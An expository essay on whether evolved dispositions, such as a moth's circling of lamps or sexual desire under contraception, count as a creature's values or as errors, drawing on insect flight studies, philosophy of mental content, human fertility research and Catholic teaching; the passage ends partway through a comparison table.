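# Evolved preferences and evolved biases: when does an inherited disposition count as a value?

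## The question and the words needed to ask it

Animals and people inherit dispositions that natural selection shaped under conditions that have since changed, and it is often unclear whether such a disposition is something the creature values or a mistake it keeps making. Most people would call a moth circling a lamp mistaken, but few would say the same of a couple using contraception, who want sex, have it, and do not want a child. Selection favoured the moth's way of steering because it worked on nights without lamps, and it favoured sexual desire because desire led to offspring. In these two cases, the disposition persists without the result that explains why it exists. The loss of that result therefore cannot by itself explain why people usually judge the moth and the couple differently, and it is not obvious what does.

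### Selection, function and mismatch

Natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, offspring inherit the differences, and some of those differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. The process involves no foresight, and given enough time, even a small advantage can make a variant common. If one animal in ten thousand carries a variant that its offspring inherit unchanged, and carriers leave on average one per cent more offspring than the rest, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. After a thousand generations, the ratio has grown by a factor of $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, and carriers make up roughly two-thirds of the population.

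An individual's fitness is its expected success in leaving copies of its genes. Health and strength matter to fitness only so far as they affect reproduction. Being killed young by lightning does not make an animal less fit than its neighbour, because fitness is expected rather than actual success. An individual can also add to its fitness by helping relatives reproduce, as when a bird helps her sister raise chicks, which carry many of the same genes she does.

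An adaptation is a trait that exists because it raised the fitness of ancestors who had it. Its evolved function is the effect that explains why selection kept it. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors, so pumping is its function and the noise is a by-product. Because both definitions concern the past, an adaptation can be harmful today, and a skill such as reading can be very useful today without being an adaptation.

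A hedgehog rolls into a ball when it meets a fox, and its spines protect it. When it does the same in front of a car, it dies. This is a mismatch, meaning that the present environment differs from the one in which selection shaped the trait, and the trait no longer has its old effect. Calling something a mismatch does not by itself imply that the animal has gone wrong, since sex with contraception is also a mismatch.

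Biologists can explain why a hedgehog rolls up in two ways. A proximate explanation describes present machinery, such as the muscle under the skin that contracts when something large comes close. An ultimate explanation describes ancestral history, in this case that foxes ate fewer of the hedgehogs that rolled up. Both can be true of the same act, but an ultimate explanation should not be mistaken for a motive. "People have sex in order to reproduce" is fair as a compressed history of the desire, but false as a report of what most couples have in mind on most occasions. No animal works out what would maximise its fitness and then does it. A creature whose actual goal was fitness would change its tastes as soon as they stopped serving that goal. Animals instead carry out the adaptations they inherited, and they go on doing so when circumstances change, which is why mismatch is possible.

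### Preference, value, heuristic, bias

A preference is an internal state that moves a creature towards some outcomes and away from others, often with enjoyment or distress. Flexibility is a useful sign of a preference, though not proof of one. A thirsty dog that finds its bowl empty will try a puddle, whereas a knee-jerk reflex doesn't switch to another movement when the first is blocked.

A value is a preference that counts as the creature's own, meaning that it is part of what the creature cares about and not just something that drives its behavior. By contrast, a smoker who is trying to quit prefers a cigarette every afternoon but badly wants to be rid of that preference. What makes a preference one's own is disputed. For people, one common test is reflective endorsement, which means approving of one's own disposition after informed and careful thought. The moth cannot reflect in this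 way, which is part of what makes it a hard case.

A heuristic is a shortcut rule that works well enough in the conditions where its user normally applies it. A fielder can catch a high ball by running so that the angle of his gaze stays constant, without calculating where the ball will land. People also judge how common a thing is by how easily examples come to mind. That often works, because common things tend to be easy to recall, but it goes wrong when rare events are memorable. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, people judged that accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease actually killed about sixteen times as many.

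That result is a bias, a systematic departure from a standard of correct belief or choice. Bias differs from noise in being systematic. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is biased, while one whose readings scatter evenly around the true weight is noisy. Both descriptions assume a true weight, and calling a disposition biased likewise assumes a standard it departs from. People who argue about evolved dispositions use at least three different standards, often without saying which.

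The standard for the death estimates was fact, along with the underlying rules of logic and probability. The charge of bias is safest here because the subjects were trying to say how many people die of each cause, and they got it wrong.

A creature's own goals are another standard, but they have to be settled before anyone can apply it. *Terminal Bias*, a post criticizing people who mistake their biases for ultimate values, uses the example of risk aversion, which is a bias for a rational agent whose goals do not include avoiding risk. Suppose a person can choose between 45 pounds for certain and a coin toss for 100 pounds or nothing. The toss is worth 50 pounds on average, so someone who cares only about average winnings over many such offers does worse by taking the 45 pounds. The same choice is not a mistake for someone who hates suspense and counts avoiding it among their goals.

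The example is contentious, as the post acknowledges in a note. In standard decision theory an agent should maximise expected utility, $\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability of each outcome $x_i$ and $u$ measures how much the agent wants it. Suppose each extra pound matters less than the one before, so that $u$ is the square root of the money. The toss then scores $0.5 \times 10 = 5$ and the certain 45 pounds scores about 6.7, so even an agent with no dislike of risk as such should take the certain money. Whether that choice is a mistake therefore depends on which goals the observer attributes to the person.

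The remaining standard is evolved function, by which a disposition is in error when it fails to do what selection kept it for. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes something close to this. The post suggests using evolutionary psychology, which explains human behaviour by the selection that shaped it, to develop a "theory of errors" about when people are wrong about their values, for instance when they act in conditions unlike those that formed them.

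An imaginary dialogue in *The rationality wars* shows how an object can be faulty by one standard and sound by another. Some Pentium processors got certain calculations wrong because a lookup table inside them held a few wrong values. The customer complains of a bug, and the manufacturer replies that the chip matches its schematic perfectly and so is working as designed. Both statements are true, because the customer is judging the chip against arithmetic and the manufacturer is judging it against the schematic. The customer can answer that the engineers meant the schematic to produce correct arithmetic, and it didn't. That argument isn't available for an organism such as a hedgehog, because nobody designed it. Its evolved function rests only on what earlier hedgehogs did and how many young they left.

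The moth and the couple both fail by the standard of evolved function. The couple make no error of fact or logic, since they know what contraception does, and it is doubtful that the moth believes anything about the lamp. The couple also achieve their own goals, while the moth's goals, if it has any, are hard to find out. The everyday verdict therefore relies on two different standards. People judge the couple by what the couple want, and the moth by what its steering evolved to do, or perhaps by what keeps a moth alive. There may be a good reason for this switch, or it may be only habit, and anyone whose argument relies on the contrast has to say which.

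### Organismal and evolutionary preference

Phil Goetz put the problem in its present form in *Only humans can have human values*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The post dates from late April 2010, judging by its place shortly before the May open thread in *2010 Articles*, the site's chronological list of posts. Goetz was arguing against the hope of extracting human values from people and installing them in a machine, but the difficulty he raised applies first to people and animals.

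He distinguished two meanings of a creature's "preference". The organismal preference is what the creature is moved by or enjoys, such as sex. The evolutionary preference is the outcome that led selection to favour the disposition, such as offspring. For a taste for sweet food, the organismal preference is for sweetness and the evolutionary preference is for nutrition.

The second term is a figure of speech, since selection has no desires. The two "preferences" can therefore diverge without any conflict within a person. The contented couple have one desire and a history that explains it, unlike a smoker trying to quit, who has two real desires that conflict.

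Goetz argues that no principled rule separates a creature's preferences from its preferred outcomes, meaning the results its dispositions produce in a given environment. He thinks a value consists of knowledge, procedures and environment together, so changing any of them changes the value.

### Three questions in one

Disputes over this thesis, and over evolved dispositions in general, tend to run together three questions:

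1. Is the disposition a preference at all, or only a mechanism with regular results?
2. If it is a preference, is it the creature's own value?
3. Should the creature keep the disposition, or act on it?

The answers to these questions can differ for the same disposition. A reflex in the spinal cord jerks a hand back from a hot stove without needing the brain's cortex. The reflex is hardly a preference, so it is hardly a value either, but there is good reason to keep it. A smoker's craving is certainly a preference, even when the smoker disowns it. A man who nurses grudges may be proud of it and still approve after a month's honest thought. His vindictiveness is then a preference and, by the test of reflection, his own, but his neighbours may still be right that he should give it up. A person can also keep a preference without acting on it, as when someone who is fond of pudding declines it.

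Some existing terms follow these divisions. *Goal completion*, a post about how an AI might tell a person's preferences from their mistakes, defines an error as selecting the wrong action and a bias as following the wrong plan. It defines a prejudice as a preference that the person has but would not agree to if they became aware of it. This last definition is useful because it allows a disposition to be a real preference that the person does not accept. The post is less helpful on preference itself, saying only that a preference is a preference. Calling an action or a plan wrong also requires a standard, which these definitions do not supply.

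Other writers do not keep these divisions. In a LessWrong comment from about 2009, Thom Blake observed that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, seemed to want to eliminate biases and keep values, and suggested that this might be most of the distinction between the two. If so, "bias" is a name for whatever one has already decided to get rid of, and calling a disposition a bias can never be a reason for getting rid of it. Goetz's post has a related weakness. He uses "value" and "preference" as synonyms, and when he presses the view that organismal preferences are a person's true ones, he takes it to follow that people must preserve whatever they turn out to prefer. That step needs an argument, because someone can grant that a liking is real and fully theirs and still decide against it.

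Evolutionary debunking arguments give one possible reason to give up a value. As Dale and Saad describe it in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, the claim is that natural selection shaped at least some human values in a way that debunks them. The usual reasoning is that if selection would have left people with a conviction whether or not it was correct, their holding it is poor evidence that it is correct. Dale and Saad think that anyone choosing values for an AI has to deal with such arguments. The arguments bear on whether a person should keep a value, but they don't show that the person never had it. An evolved origin also isn't enough by itself to condemn a disposition, since parents' love for their children has one too, and that is no reason for parents to think less of it.

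The couple clearly have a preference, but whether the moth has one depends on what happens inside it when it flies near a light.

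## The moth and the lamp

Goetz asks his readers to suppose that a moth's brain directs its flight by holding a constant angle to the moon. The moon is so distant that its direction hardly changes as the moth moves, so a constant angle gives a straight course. Around a nearby lamp, the same rule gives a curve. Let $\alpha$ be the angle between the moth's heading and the direction of the lamp, and $\varphi$ the angle through which the moth has travelled around the lamp, in radians. Its distance from the lamp is then

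$$r = r_0\,e^{-\varphi\cot\alpha}$$

where $r_0$ is its starting distance. This curve is a logarithmic spiral. At an angle of 80 degrees, each full turn leaves the moth at about a third of its previous distance, and at exactly 90 degrees it circles without getting any closer.

Goetz asks whether such a moth has a belief about the moon, a preference towards the moon, or an instinctive motor program. Each description implies a different verdict on the circling. If the moth believes the lamp is the moon, it is mistaken. If it prefers to keep a bright light at a certain angle, it is getting what it prefers. If it only runs a motor program, it is neither mistaken nor getting what it prefers. Goetz thinks no brain divides its knowledge into beliefs, preferences and procedures, so nothing inside the moth makes one description correct.

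He admitted that the story about the moon was controversial, but added that "the competing hypotheses would give similar talking points". Biologists have learned much since 2010 about how insects behave near lamps, so we can now check that claim.

### How insects fly near a lamp

The moon compass was one theory among several. *The impact of artificial light at night on nocturnal insects*, a review by Owens and Lewis (2018), also lists the theories that a lamp looks like open sky to insects, that they respond to illusory dark bands at the edge of the light, and that glare disorients them. No theory explained every species equally well. Few researchers had the three-dimensional recordings needed to decide between them, because small animals are hard to film in the dark.

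Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues made such recordings in two settings for *Why flying insects gather at artificial light* (2024). In Costa Rica, they collected 477 short stereo videos of wild insects from ten orders, mostly moths. In the laboratory, they fixed tiny marker frames to 27 moths and dragonflies and tracked their position and tilt over 538 flights around a lamp.

The insects mostly flew at right angles to the direction of the light, with their backs tilted towards it, and rarely flew straight at it. Their tilt was scored from −1 (back turned away from the lamp) to 1 (back turned towards it). The laboratory insects scored between 0.79 and 0.84, while dragonflies in darkness scored 0.17. Outdoors, some insects orbited the lamp, some climbed steeply away from it until they stalled, and some flew over it, turned upside down and dived to the ground.

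Fabian and colleagues attribute all of this to the dorsal light response, a reflex that keeps an insect's back towards the brightest part of its surroundings. Throughout the history of insect flight, that was normally the sky, even at night, so the reflex kept insects upright. Scientific American's *Why Insects Are Lured to Lights in the Night* explains that insects need such a cue because their small sense organs and rapid acceleration make it hard for them to feel which way is down. When the brightest thing is a lamp off to one side, the insect tilts its back towards it. Its wings push it roughly forwards and in the direction its back faces, so it curves around the lamp.

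To see whether the reflex was enough to trap an insect, the team simulated one whose wing force kept a fixed direction relative to its body. Its steering response was

$$k_1\theta + k_2\gamma + k_3\beta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the insect's back and the lamp, $\gamma$ the angle between its back and true vertical, and $\beta$ the angle between its body and its direction of travel. The constants set how strongly the insect corrects each angle. With one set of constants, the simulation reproduced the orbits, stalls and dives, depending on where the insect started. In 300 runs with randomised settings, the typical insect stayed at about the same distance from the lamp. When the team removed the first term, it flew away at a median of 1.85 metres per second. No term in the expression concerns distance from the lamp, so the simulated insect stays near the light without steering to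 get there.

Fabian and colleagues also tested the moon-compass theory directly. An insect that used a lamp as a compass would keep it on the same side of its body. The team switched between two lamps while wild insects were orbiting, and in 37 recordings the insect went on to orbit the newly lit lamp. In 25 of those, it reversed the direction of its orbit, which put the lamp on its other side. The team also did not see the logarithmic spirals that the theory predicts, and the theory can't explain why insects turn over above a lamp.

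These findings apply only close to the light, since the team did not test what brings insets there from farther away. The team cites an earlier experiment in which only 2 of 50 moths released 85 metres from a lamp ended their flight at it, and suggests that lamps may trap passing insects without attracting distant ones. Jacqueline Degen and colleagues reached a compatible result in 2024 by tracking moths with radar. Only about 4 per cent flew to a streetlight, although the lights disturbed the orientation of several species. The effect depended on whether the moon was above the horizon, and Degen does not yet have a precise explanation, according to the University of Würzburg. A compass that uses the moon may therefore matter at longer range.

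Some species also behave differently. Three oleander hawkmoths flew level over the laboratory lamps, as did vinegar flies. In *Phototaxis Characteristics of Lymantria xylina* (2025), a third of the males of another moth species flew directly towards the lamp, which we would not expect from dorsal tilting. *Flight in the dark* (Maya, Lerner and colleagues, 2026) reports that flying insects also differ in their responses to darkness, so they may not all rely on light in the same way.

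The most direct recent challenge is *Why are insects attracted to light?* (Gollo 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Gollo proposes that flying towards light is an adaptation for finding mates, because insects on mating flights are more likely to meet if they head the same way. In his simulations, light-directed flight took over the population in more than 90 per cent of runs when the insects had a lot of inertia, while undirected flight did better under some other conditions. The simulations show that this strategy could be advantageous, but not that any insect uses it. The proposal also does not obviously explain why insects turn upside down over a lamp.

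The dorsal light response is currently the best explanation of what happens within a few metres of a lamp. Goetz was right that, even after the change of theory, we can still ask whether the insect believes the lamp is overhead, prefers to have light on its back, or merely runs a program. But how plausible each description is depends on the theory. If Gollo is right, some insects head for lights much as people reach for sweets, and it is reasonable to attribute a preference for light to them. If Fabian and colleagues are right, circling is a side effect of staying level, and the insect need not have any liking for it.

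The experiment with two lamps also shows that behaviour can reveal more than Goetz's example suggests. A compass or a levelling reflex could keep a moth near a single lamp, but the moth would behave differently depending on which it used when someone switched the lights. The result counts against the moth believing that the lamp is the moon, though it doesn't settle whether the reflex involves a belief.

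### Moths from brightly lit towns

Selection can change the disposition itself. Altermatt and Ebert (2016), in *Reduced flight-to-light behaviour of moth populations exposed to long-term urban light pollution*, compared spindle ermine moths from towns that had been brightly lit for decades with others from dark countryside. They collected the moths as young caterpillars, reared them all under the same conditions, and released the adults at one end of a large cage with a light trap at the other. They tested 728 urban and 320 rural moths, according to Scientific American's *Moths in Cities Don't Flock to Bright Lights*. Nearly all the rural moths flew to the lamp, but only about two-thirds of the urban ones did.

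A later study suggests that some urban moths may have flown to the light less often because they moved around less, not because they had stopped making a mistake or lost a taste for lamps. Van de Schoot, Merckx and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary change in flight-to-light response in urban moths*, measured 680 of the moths from the original experiment, which the researchers had kept in a freezer. The forewings of urban males were 3.9 per cent smaller in area than those of rural males, and urban females had narrower wings. Females with smaller wings were less likely to have flown to the light, and males showed a weaker tendency in the same direction. This explanation assumes that moths with smaller wings fly less.

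The evidence for this is a correlation, and the researchers did not measure the moths' eyes. They also note that the caterpillars came from the wild, so effects passed on by their mothers could explain some of the difference. Rearing two generations in the laboratory would help separate those effects from genetic change.

Even if moths' reduced flight to lamps were purely genetic, we could not tell from that alone whether selection had corrected an error or changed a preference. A moth with a better way of telling which way is up would survive in a town, but so would one with an aversion to lamps or one that seldom flew. The better sense of direction would correct an error, the aversion would change a preference, and flying less would do neither.

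Van de Schoot and colleagues describe the effect of artificial light as an ecological trap, in which a cue that has become misleading leads an animal to choose a place where it survives or reproduces less well than it would elsewhere. Mayflies, for example, lay eggs on dry asphalt because it polarises light much as water does. On a strict definition, the animal must choose the worse place at least as readily as a better one. Mayflies do choose the asphalt, but a moth that loses its sense of up while passing a lamp has not chosen the lamp over anything, so its case does not meet that definition.

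### The frog and the pellet

Some philosophers use evolved function to say when a simple creature is in error, without having to know what it wants. On these accounts, a signal inside an animal has a content, which is the condition the signal represents. Evolved function determines that content, and the animal is in error when the signal occurs but the condition does not hold.

Their standard example is a frog catching flies. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described nerve fibres that respond when a small dark object moves across a frog's view. The frog snaps at such objects, whether they are flies or small pellets. It seems natural to call snapping at a pellet a mistake, since selection kept the response because it fed frogs, and pellets are not food.

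It is hard to say what the signal is about. In the ponds where frogs evolved, most small dark moving things were flies, and flies were food, so the frogs' successful snaps fit three readings of the signal, "fly", "small dark moving thing" and "food". The frog is wrong about the pellet if the signal means "fly" or "food", but not if it means "small dark moving thing", since the pellet is one. Jerry Fodor pressed this objection in *A Theory of Content* (1990), arguing that a history of selection cannot determine which description is correct when the descriptions always applied together.

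Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander answer by focusing on different parts of that history. In *Biosemantics* (1989), Millikan looks at the systems that use the signal. Snapping and swallowing helped the frog's ancestors only when the object was nourishing, so she takes the signal to mean food. In *Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning* (1995), Neander looks at what the visual system has the function of detecting. The frog's eye cannot distinguish food from pellets, and it helped feed the frog by detecting small, dark, moving things. On her account, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has seen correctly, even though the pellet isn't food. A frog whose damaged vision made it respond to the wrong shapes would be in error.

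Fred Dretske's *Misrepresentation* (1986) draws a more cautious conclusion from bacteria that carry tiny internal magnets. Oxygen is poisonous to these bacteria, and in the northern hemisphere their magnets guide them down towards water with little of it. A bar magnet can draw them up to their deaths. One can say that their internal magnets misrepresented where the oxygen was, or that they correctly indicated the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske thought that function alone could not settle which description is right. He argued that a creature can be definitely mistaken about something only if it can learn new signs of it, because then what it represents can't be reduced to a fixed list of cues.

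These accounts disagree about the moth too. On Millikan's account, the moth's signal means that up is in a certain direction, which is false near a lamp. On Neander's, it more plausibly means that the brightest region is in that direction, which is true. On Dretske's, an unlearned reflex tied to brightness is too simple to be definitely wrong about anything.

Daniel Dennett replies with an example in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987). He imagines a drinks machine built to accept American quarters and then moved to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. On the first day, one might say that the machine mistakes the local coin for a quarter. After its new owners have kept it for years because it accepts that coin, accepting it seems to be the machine's job. Nothing inside the machine has changed, and Dennett thinks there is no deeper fact about what its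 internal state really meant all along. He thinks the same of the frog, which natural selection designed.

This seems right about the frog, though some readings are better than others. Nothing in the history of frogs suggests that the signal is about the temperature of the pond. A few readings remain plausible, and for many purposes a biologist can use any of them. The choice matters when someone wants to call the animal mistaken, because it is mistaken on some of these readings and not on others. Anyone who says that the moth is in error needs a reason to read its signal as "up" rather than "brightest region", and the moth's evolutionary history fits both.

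### A sound mechanism in abnormal conditions

Whichever reading is right, the moth near the lamp is not malfunctioning. A trait malfunctions when it can't do its job even in the conditions in which it normally worked. A moth with damaged eyes, for example, might fly badly under an open sky. Fabian and colleagues showed that the insects they filmed had no such defect. When they shone an ultraviolet lamp up onto a white sheet overhead, the sheet acted as an artificial sky and insects mostly flew normally beneath it. Only two turned over in 55 recordings. When they shone a lamp down onto a sheet on the ground, insects turned over in 42 of 46 recordings.

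The two arrangements differed in where the light came from. In both, the insects' reflex turned their backs towards the brightest region, as it had done for their ancestors. A compass beside an iron girder fails in a similar way, and it works again once it is moved away from the girder. If the moth makes an error, a person can correct the error by moving or shielding the lamp, without changing the moth.

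### When a bias is also a preference

Biologists who study courtship often treat biases and preferences as compatible, whereas Goetz asks whether the circling moth is acting on a bias or expressing its preferences, as though these were alternatives. These biologists use "sensory bias" for a tendency of an animal's senses to respond more strongly to some stimuli than to others. A sensory bias that evolved for one purpose, such as finding food, can also affect the animal's choice of mate.

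Guppies are a likely example. Female guppies in many streams prefer males with orange patches. Helen Rodd and colleagues, in *A possible non-sexual origin of mate preference* (2002), found that guppies of both sexes approach orange objects even when no mate is involved, and that wild guppies eat orange fruit that falls into the water. Where guppies were more strongly drawn to orange objects, females also more strongly preferred orange males. The researchers suggest that the mate preference may have begun as a by-product of a taste for fruit.

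If so, one disposition is both a bias and a preference. "Bias" describes a tendency in the female's senses and its possible origin, and "preference" describes how she chooses a mate. Neither word implies that she has chosen badly, because an orange male may be a good father. "Bias" in this sense does not mean a systematic departure from a standard, so finding that a preference began as a sensory bias is no evidence that the preference is a mistake.

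### What the moth lacks

The guppy chooses between males, but the moth probably does not choose to circle the lamp. Flexibility is a sign of preference, and insects near a lamp show little of it. Fabian and colleagues saw insects turn over above a light, right themselves below it, then climb and turn over again. The insects kept tilting their backs towards the lamp even when this made them crash. By contrast, when a male moth following a female's scent loses it, he sweeps from side to side until he finds it again. This is reasonable evidence that he has something like a preference for reaching her, and it is much stronger than any evidence that moths prefer to circle lamps.

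Fabian and colleagues mention evidence that mature hawkmoths can feed while ignoring bright lamps, and suggest that an insect's internal state may suppress the reflex to turn its back to the light. Feeding may therefore take priority over the reflex in a hungry moth, but hunger could simply switch the reflex off without the moth comparing the two. To weigh circling against feeding or mating, a moth would need to represent them as alternatives, and the flight recordings provide no evidence that it can.

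In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), Millikan argues that the simplest signals describe the world and direct behaviour at once. The frog's signal can mean both that food is there and that the frog should snap at it. Beliefs and desires become separate only in creatures that can use the same information for different ends. On this view, the signal behind the moth's tilt combines the two roles, which would explain why Goetz's choice between belief and preference seems forced. The distinction could still apply to people.

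On the best current account of why moths circle lamps, the circling is therefore not a preference. It may still be bad for the moth, because a moth trapped at a lamp is not feeding or finding a mate, which it does seem to pursue. An observer can make that judgement without appealing to what the moth's steering evolved to do. The moth cannot make it, whereas a couple using contraception can consider having a child and decide against it.

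## Contraception

Goetz uses contraception to show what people seem to count as their true preferences. His reasoning has three steps:

1. Humans like having sex, and selection favoured that liking because sex led to children.
2. We do not say that people who use birth control are in error.
3. This suggests that we take our true preferences to be the organismal ones, which bring pleasant experiences, and not the evolutionary ones.

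Goetz does not accept the rule in step 3. He applies it to junk food, snakes and male violence, where he expects readers to dislike the results, and concludes that our intuitions follow no consistent rule. The argument therefore works only if people share the verdict on contraception and step 3 correctly explains that verdict, and other explanations are possible.

### Why people don't aim at fitness

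People, like other animals, carry out inherited adaptations instead of aiming at fitness. Tooby and Cosmides (1992) argued in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* that evolutionary theory never implied otherwise. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes their reason, which is that selection "cannot directly 'see' an individual organism in a specific situation". A couple have already acted by the time their contraception affects how many descendants they leave, so selection can only change which dispositions are common in later generations.

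Yudkowsky popularised the claim in two essays from 2007. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, he distinguishes a trait's cause, present shape, consequences and meaning. The first two correspond roughly to ultimate and proximate explanations. For a couple using contraception, the consequence of sexual desire is sex without a child, and its meaning is whatever they make of it. Only the shape is a feature of the desire itself, so the couple could not find its cause by examining their desire, however closely they looked.

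The other essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, describes creatures that care only about fitness. They would have sex only to reproduce. Women past menopause would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves once they became a burden on the family. Yudkowsky points out that nobody had an explicit concept of fitness in this sense before the twentieth century. Selection instead gave people many separate desires that used to go along with reproduction.

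The psychologist Steven Pinker likewise argued in Discover magazine against the slogan that people strive to spread their genes. He listed contraception, adoption, vows of celibacy and people in India who sold their blood to buy cinema tickets as counterexamples. Pinker finds it strained to explain celibacy by supposing that celibate people help to raise large broods of nieces and nephews. Genes in eggs and sperm cannot see the world or move muscles, so they affect behaviour only by helping to build a brain, which has goals of its own. A few people do seem to strive to spread their genes, such as a fertility doctor who inseminated patients with his own semen, but they are notable because they are so unusual.

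A defender of the slogan could say that organisms maximise *expected* fitness, and that their expectations are out of date. That reply works better for the moth than for the couple, who correctly expect the pill to prevent a pregnancy. To keep the slogan, the defender would have to say that the couple also expect sex to produce a child. Neither of them expects this, and learning that it is false doesn't change what they do.

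### The evidence from modern families

Using contraception does not by itself prove that people leave fewer descendants than they could. A couple might have two children instead of six, spend more on each, and end up with more great-grandchildren. To rule that out, researchers need to know how many descendants people leave.

Daniel Vining set out the problem in *Social versus reproductive success* (1986). If people used favourable circumstances to leave more descendants, wealthier people should have more children. Vining reviewed data from modern urban societies and found the reverse: wealth, success and measured aptitude were all associated with lower fertility. The exception was people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when fertility was rising. Vining noted that sociobiologists most often cited this same group in support of their theory. Liu and Lummaa (2013) credit his challenge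 with drawing evolutionary biologists to the fertility transition, in which the average number of children per woman fell from more than four to about two.

Low fertility among successful people could mean that they no longer seek mates as their ancestors did, or that they do but fewer children result. To separate these possibilities, Pérusse's *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* (1993) compared social status with number of children and with mating success in a representative sample of men. He estimated mating success from the men's reports of their partners and how often they had sex. Status was unrelated to the number of children. But it accounted for as much as 62 per cent of the variation in mating success, according to the abstract circulated in *Commentators Wanted on Reproductive Success*. Pérusse concluded that high-status men would also have had more children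 without contraception and monogamy. Men may exaggerate their sex lives, and if high-status men exaggerate more, the true link is weaker. Taken at face value, though, the result is what we would expect if men were still acting on old adaptations that no longer affected how many children they had.

Neither study followed families for long enough to test whether having fewer children pays off later. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, did so with 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929. They used national registers to trace the descendants of these people up to the end of 2009. Many of those descendants were still young, so the team estimated each original member's fitness as

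$$W = \sum_j r_j v_j$$

where $r_j$ is the member's genetic relatedness to living descendant $j$, and $v_j$ is the number of further children that descendant could expect to have. Relatedness is 0.5 for a child and 0.25 for a grandchild, so a grandchild who could expect 1.2 more children added 0.3 to the total.

Estimated fitness, $W$, rose in an essentially straight line with the number of children, with no sign of levelling off even in the largest families. If small families increased fitness in the long run, $W$ would have peaked at some moderate number of children. The members had 1.7 children on average, far below the number associated with the highest fitness. This was true of people from both richer and poorer backgrounds.

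Members who grew up in families with one or two children did get better school marks than those from families with seven or more, by about a third of a standard deviation. They were also more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. Some of these advantages persisted in weaker form among their grandchildren. But the descendants of small families were no more likely to survive or marry, and they did not have more children.

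Goodman and colleagues compare this with a hypothesis from the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan. He suggests that people evolved to strive for wealth and status, and to balance the number of their children against these goals, because wealth and status used to predict how many children would survive and reproduce. In Sweden nearly all children now survive and few people are too poor to have any, but people still strive for wealth and status. On this hypothesis, a couple who limit their family are enjoying sex without conceiving, but they are also acting on other inherited preferences, such as wanting their children to do well.

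The study followed one generation from one part of a single country, and an association across families cannot show exactly what another child would have done for a particular couple. Some of Vining's evidence also looks less general than it did. Fieder (2022) cites several recent studies in which men with higher incomes had more children, and one that found the same among younger women. Fieder argues that researchers may have been too quick to call modern fertility maladaptive. These findings weaken the claim that more successful people now have fewer children. But even if richer people have somewhat more children than poorer people, the Swedish results suggest that neither group has as many as would maximise their fitness.

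The evidence supports the claim that people in rich societies leave fewer descendants than they could, but we can't yet tell from it whether anyone who does so has made a mistake.

### The case for no error

A woman who takes the pill to avoid pregnancy normally knows the facts and gets what she wants. If a friend explained that sexual desire spread because it led to offspring, she would learn something about her ancestors but have no new reason to stop taking the pill. People usually give up a mistake when someone points it out. A man walking north to reach a town in the south turns round when he sees a map, because he wants to reach the town. The woman never wanted to maximise her fitness, so the explanation doesn't show that she has made a mistake.

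The standard in this argument is her own goals, so anyone who thinks those goals could be mistaken will find the argument incomplete. The argument does not depend on Goetz's idea that true preferences are the ones that bring pleasure, since a woman who got little pleasure from sex but valued the closeness would be equally free of error.

### Reproductive interests

The evolutionary biologist Richard Alexander held, in *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987), that people's interests are ultimately reproductive. If so, the woman could get everything she wants and still act against her interests. This is more plausible than it may sound, because something can be in an organism's interest without the organism wanting it. Treatment can be in the interest of a patient who refuses it, and water is good for a plant, which has no desires. An account of interests has to cover these cases, and biology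 offers one that applies equally to plants, frogs and people. On this account, something is in an organism's interest when it helps the organism leave copies of its genes, so most of the people in the Uppsala study acted against their own interests by having so few children.

Reproduction can be bad for the one who reproduces. Many Pacific salmon die after spawning. Spawning is how they leave descendants, but it seems odd to say that dying this way is the best thing that could happen to the fish. In people, fitness and well-being can differ even more. Suppose a clinic took eggs left over from a woman's treatment and used them, without her knowledge, to produce fifty children whom she never met. Her fitness would rise enormously, yet it is hard to see how her life would have gone any better, and she might reasonably feel wronged. One can still define "interests" as whatever raises fitness,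 but then saying that contraception is against her interests only means that it lowers her fitness, which she already knew or would not care about.

Alexander did not think that people are obliged to serve their genes. He used reproductive interests mainly to explain why people's aims conflict. A criticism of contraception based on his account would need the further premise that people ought to pursue their reproductive interests, which does not follow from the biology.

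### The purpose of the act

Catholic teaching condemns contraception on other grounds. Pope Paul VI's encyclical *Humanae Vitae* (1968) teaches that sex within marriage has two meanings, uniting the couple and begetting children, and that people may not deliberately separate them. It forbids couples to do anything intended to make sex infertile, but allows those with serious reasons to avoid a child to limit sex to days when the woman cannot conceive.

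Many people find this distinction arbitrary, since both couples are trying to avoid a child. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe defended it in *Contraception and Chastity* (1972) by distinguishing a further purpose someone has in doing an act from the intention that makes it the kind of act it is. The couple who wait for an infertile day have ordinary intercourse, and their wish to avoid a child explains only the timing. The couple who use contraception intend the act itself to be infertile, so in Anscombe's view they are not performing the kind of act by which people have children. A couple who are sterile through no choice of their own still perform that kind of act.

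Anscombe also argued that anyone who accepts contraceptive sex gives up the main ground for objecting to other sexual acts that cannot lead to children, including sex between men. In 1972 she could expect many readers to find this alarming, but readers who see nothing wrong with those acts can accept the consequence without weakening their position. They can also ask why the kind of act should matter so much when both couples are deliberately avoiding having a child. Anscombe's answer depends on a view of what sex and marriage are for, which her account of intention does not establish by itself.

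Her verdict also differs in kind from Alexander's. She claims that what the couple want to do is wrong, not that they misunderstand the facts or fail to get what they want. That addresses whether they should act on their preference, but not whether the preference is really theirs.

Goetz says Catholics hold that an underlying purpose always overrides organismal preference, and he equates that purpose with what he calls evolutionary preference. The Catholic idea of purpose and evolutionary preference both link sex to children, but they differ on other practices.

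| Practice | Usual effect on the person's fitness | Catholic teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the pill to avoid a child | Lowers it | Forbids it |
| Having sex only on infertile days, for serious reasons | Lowers it | Permits it |
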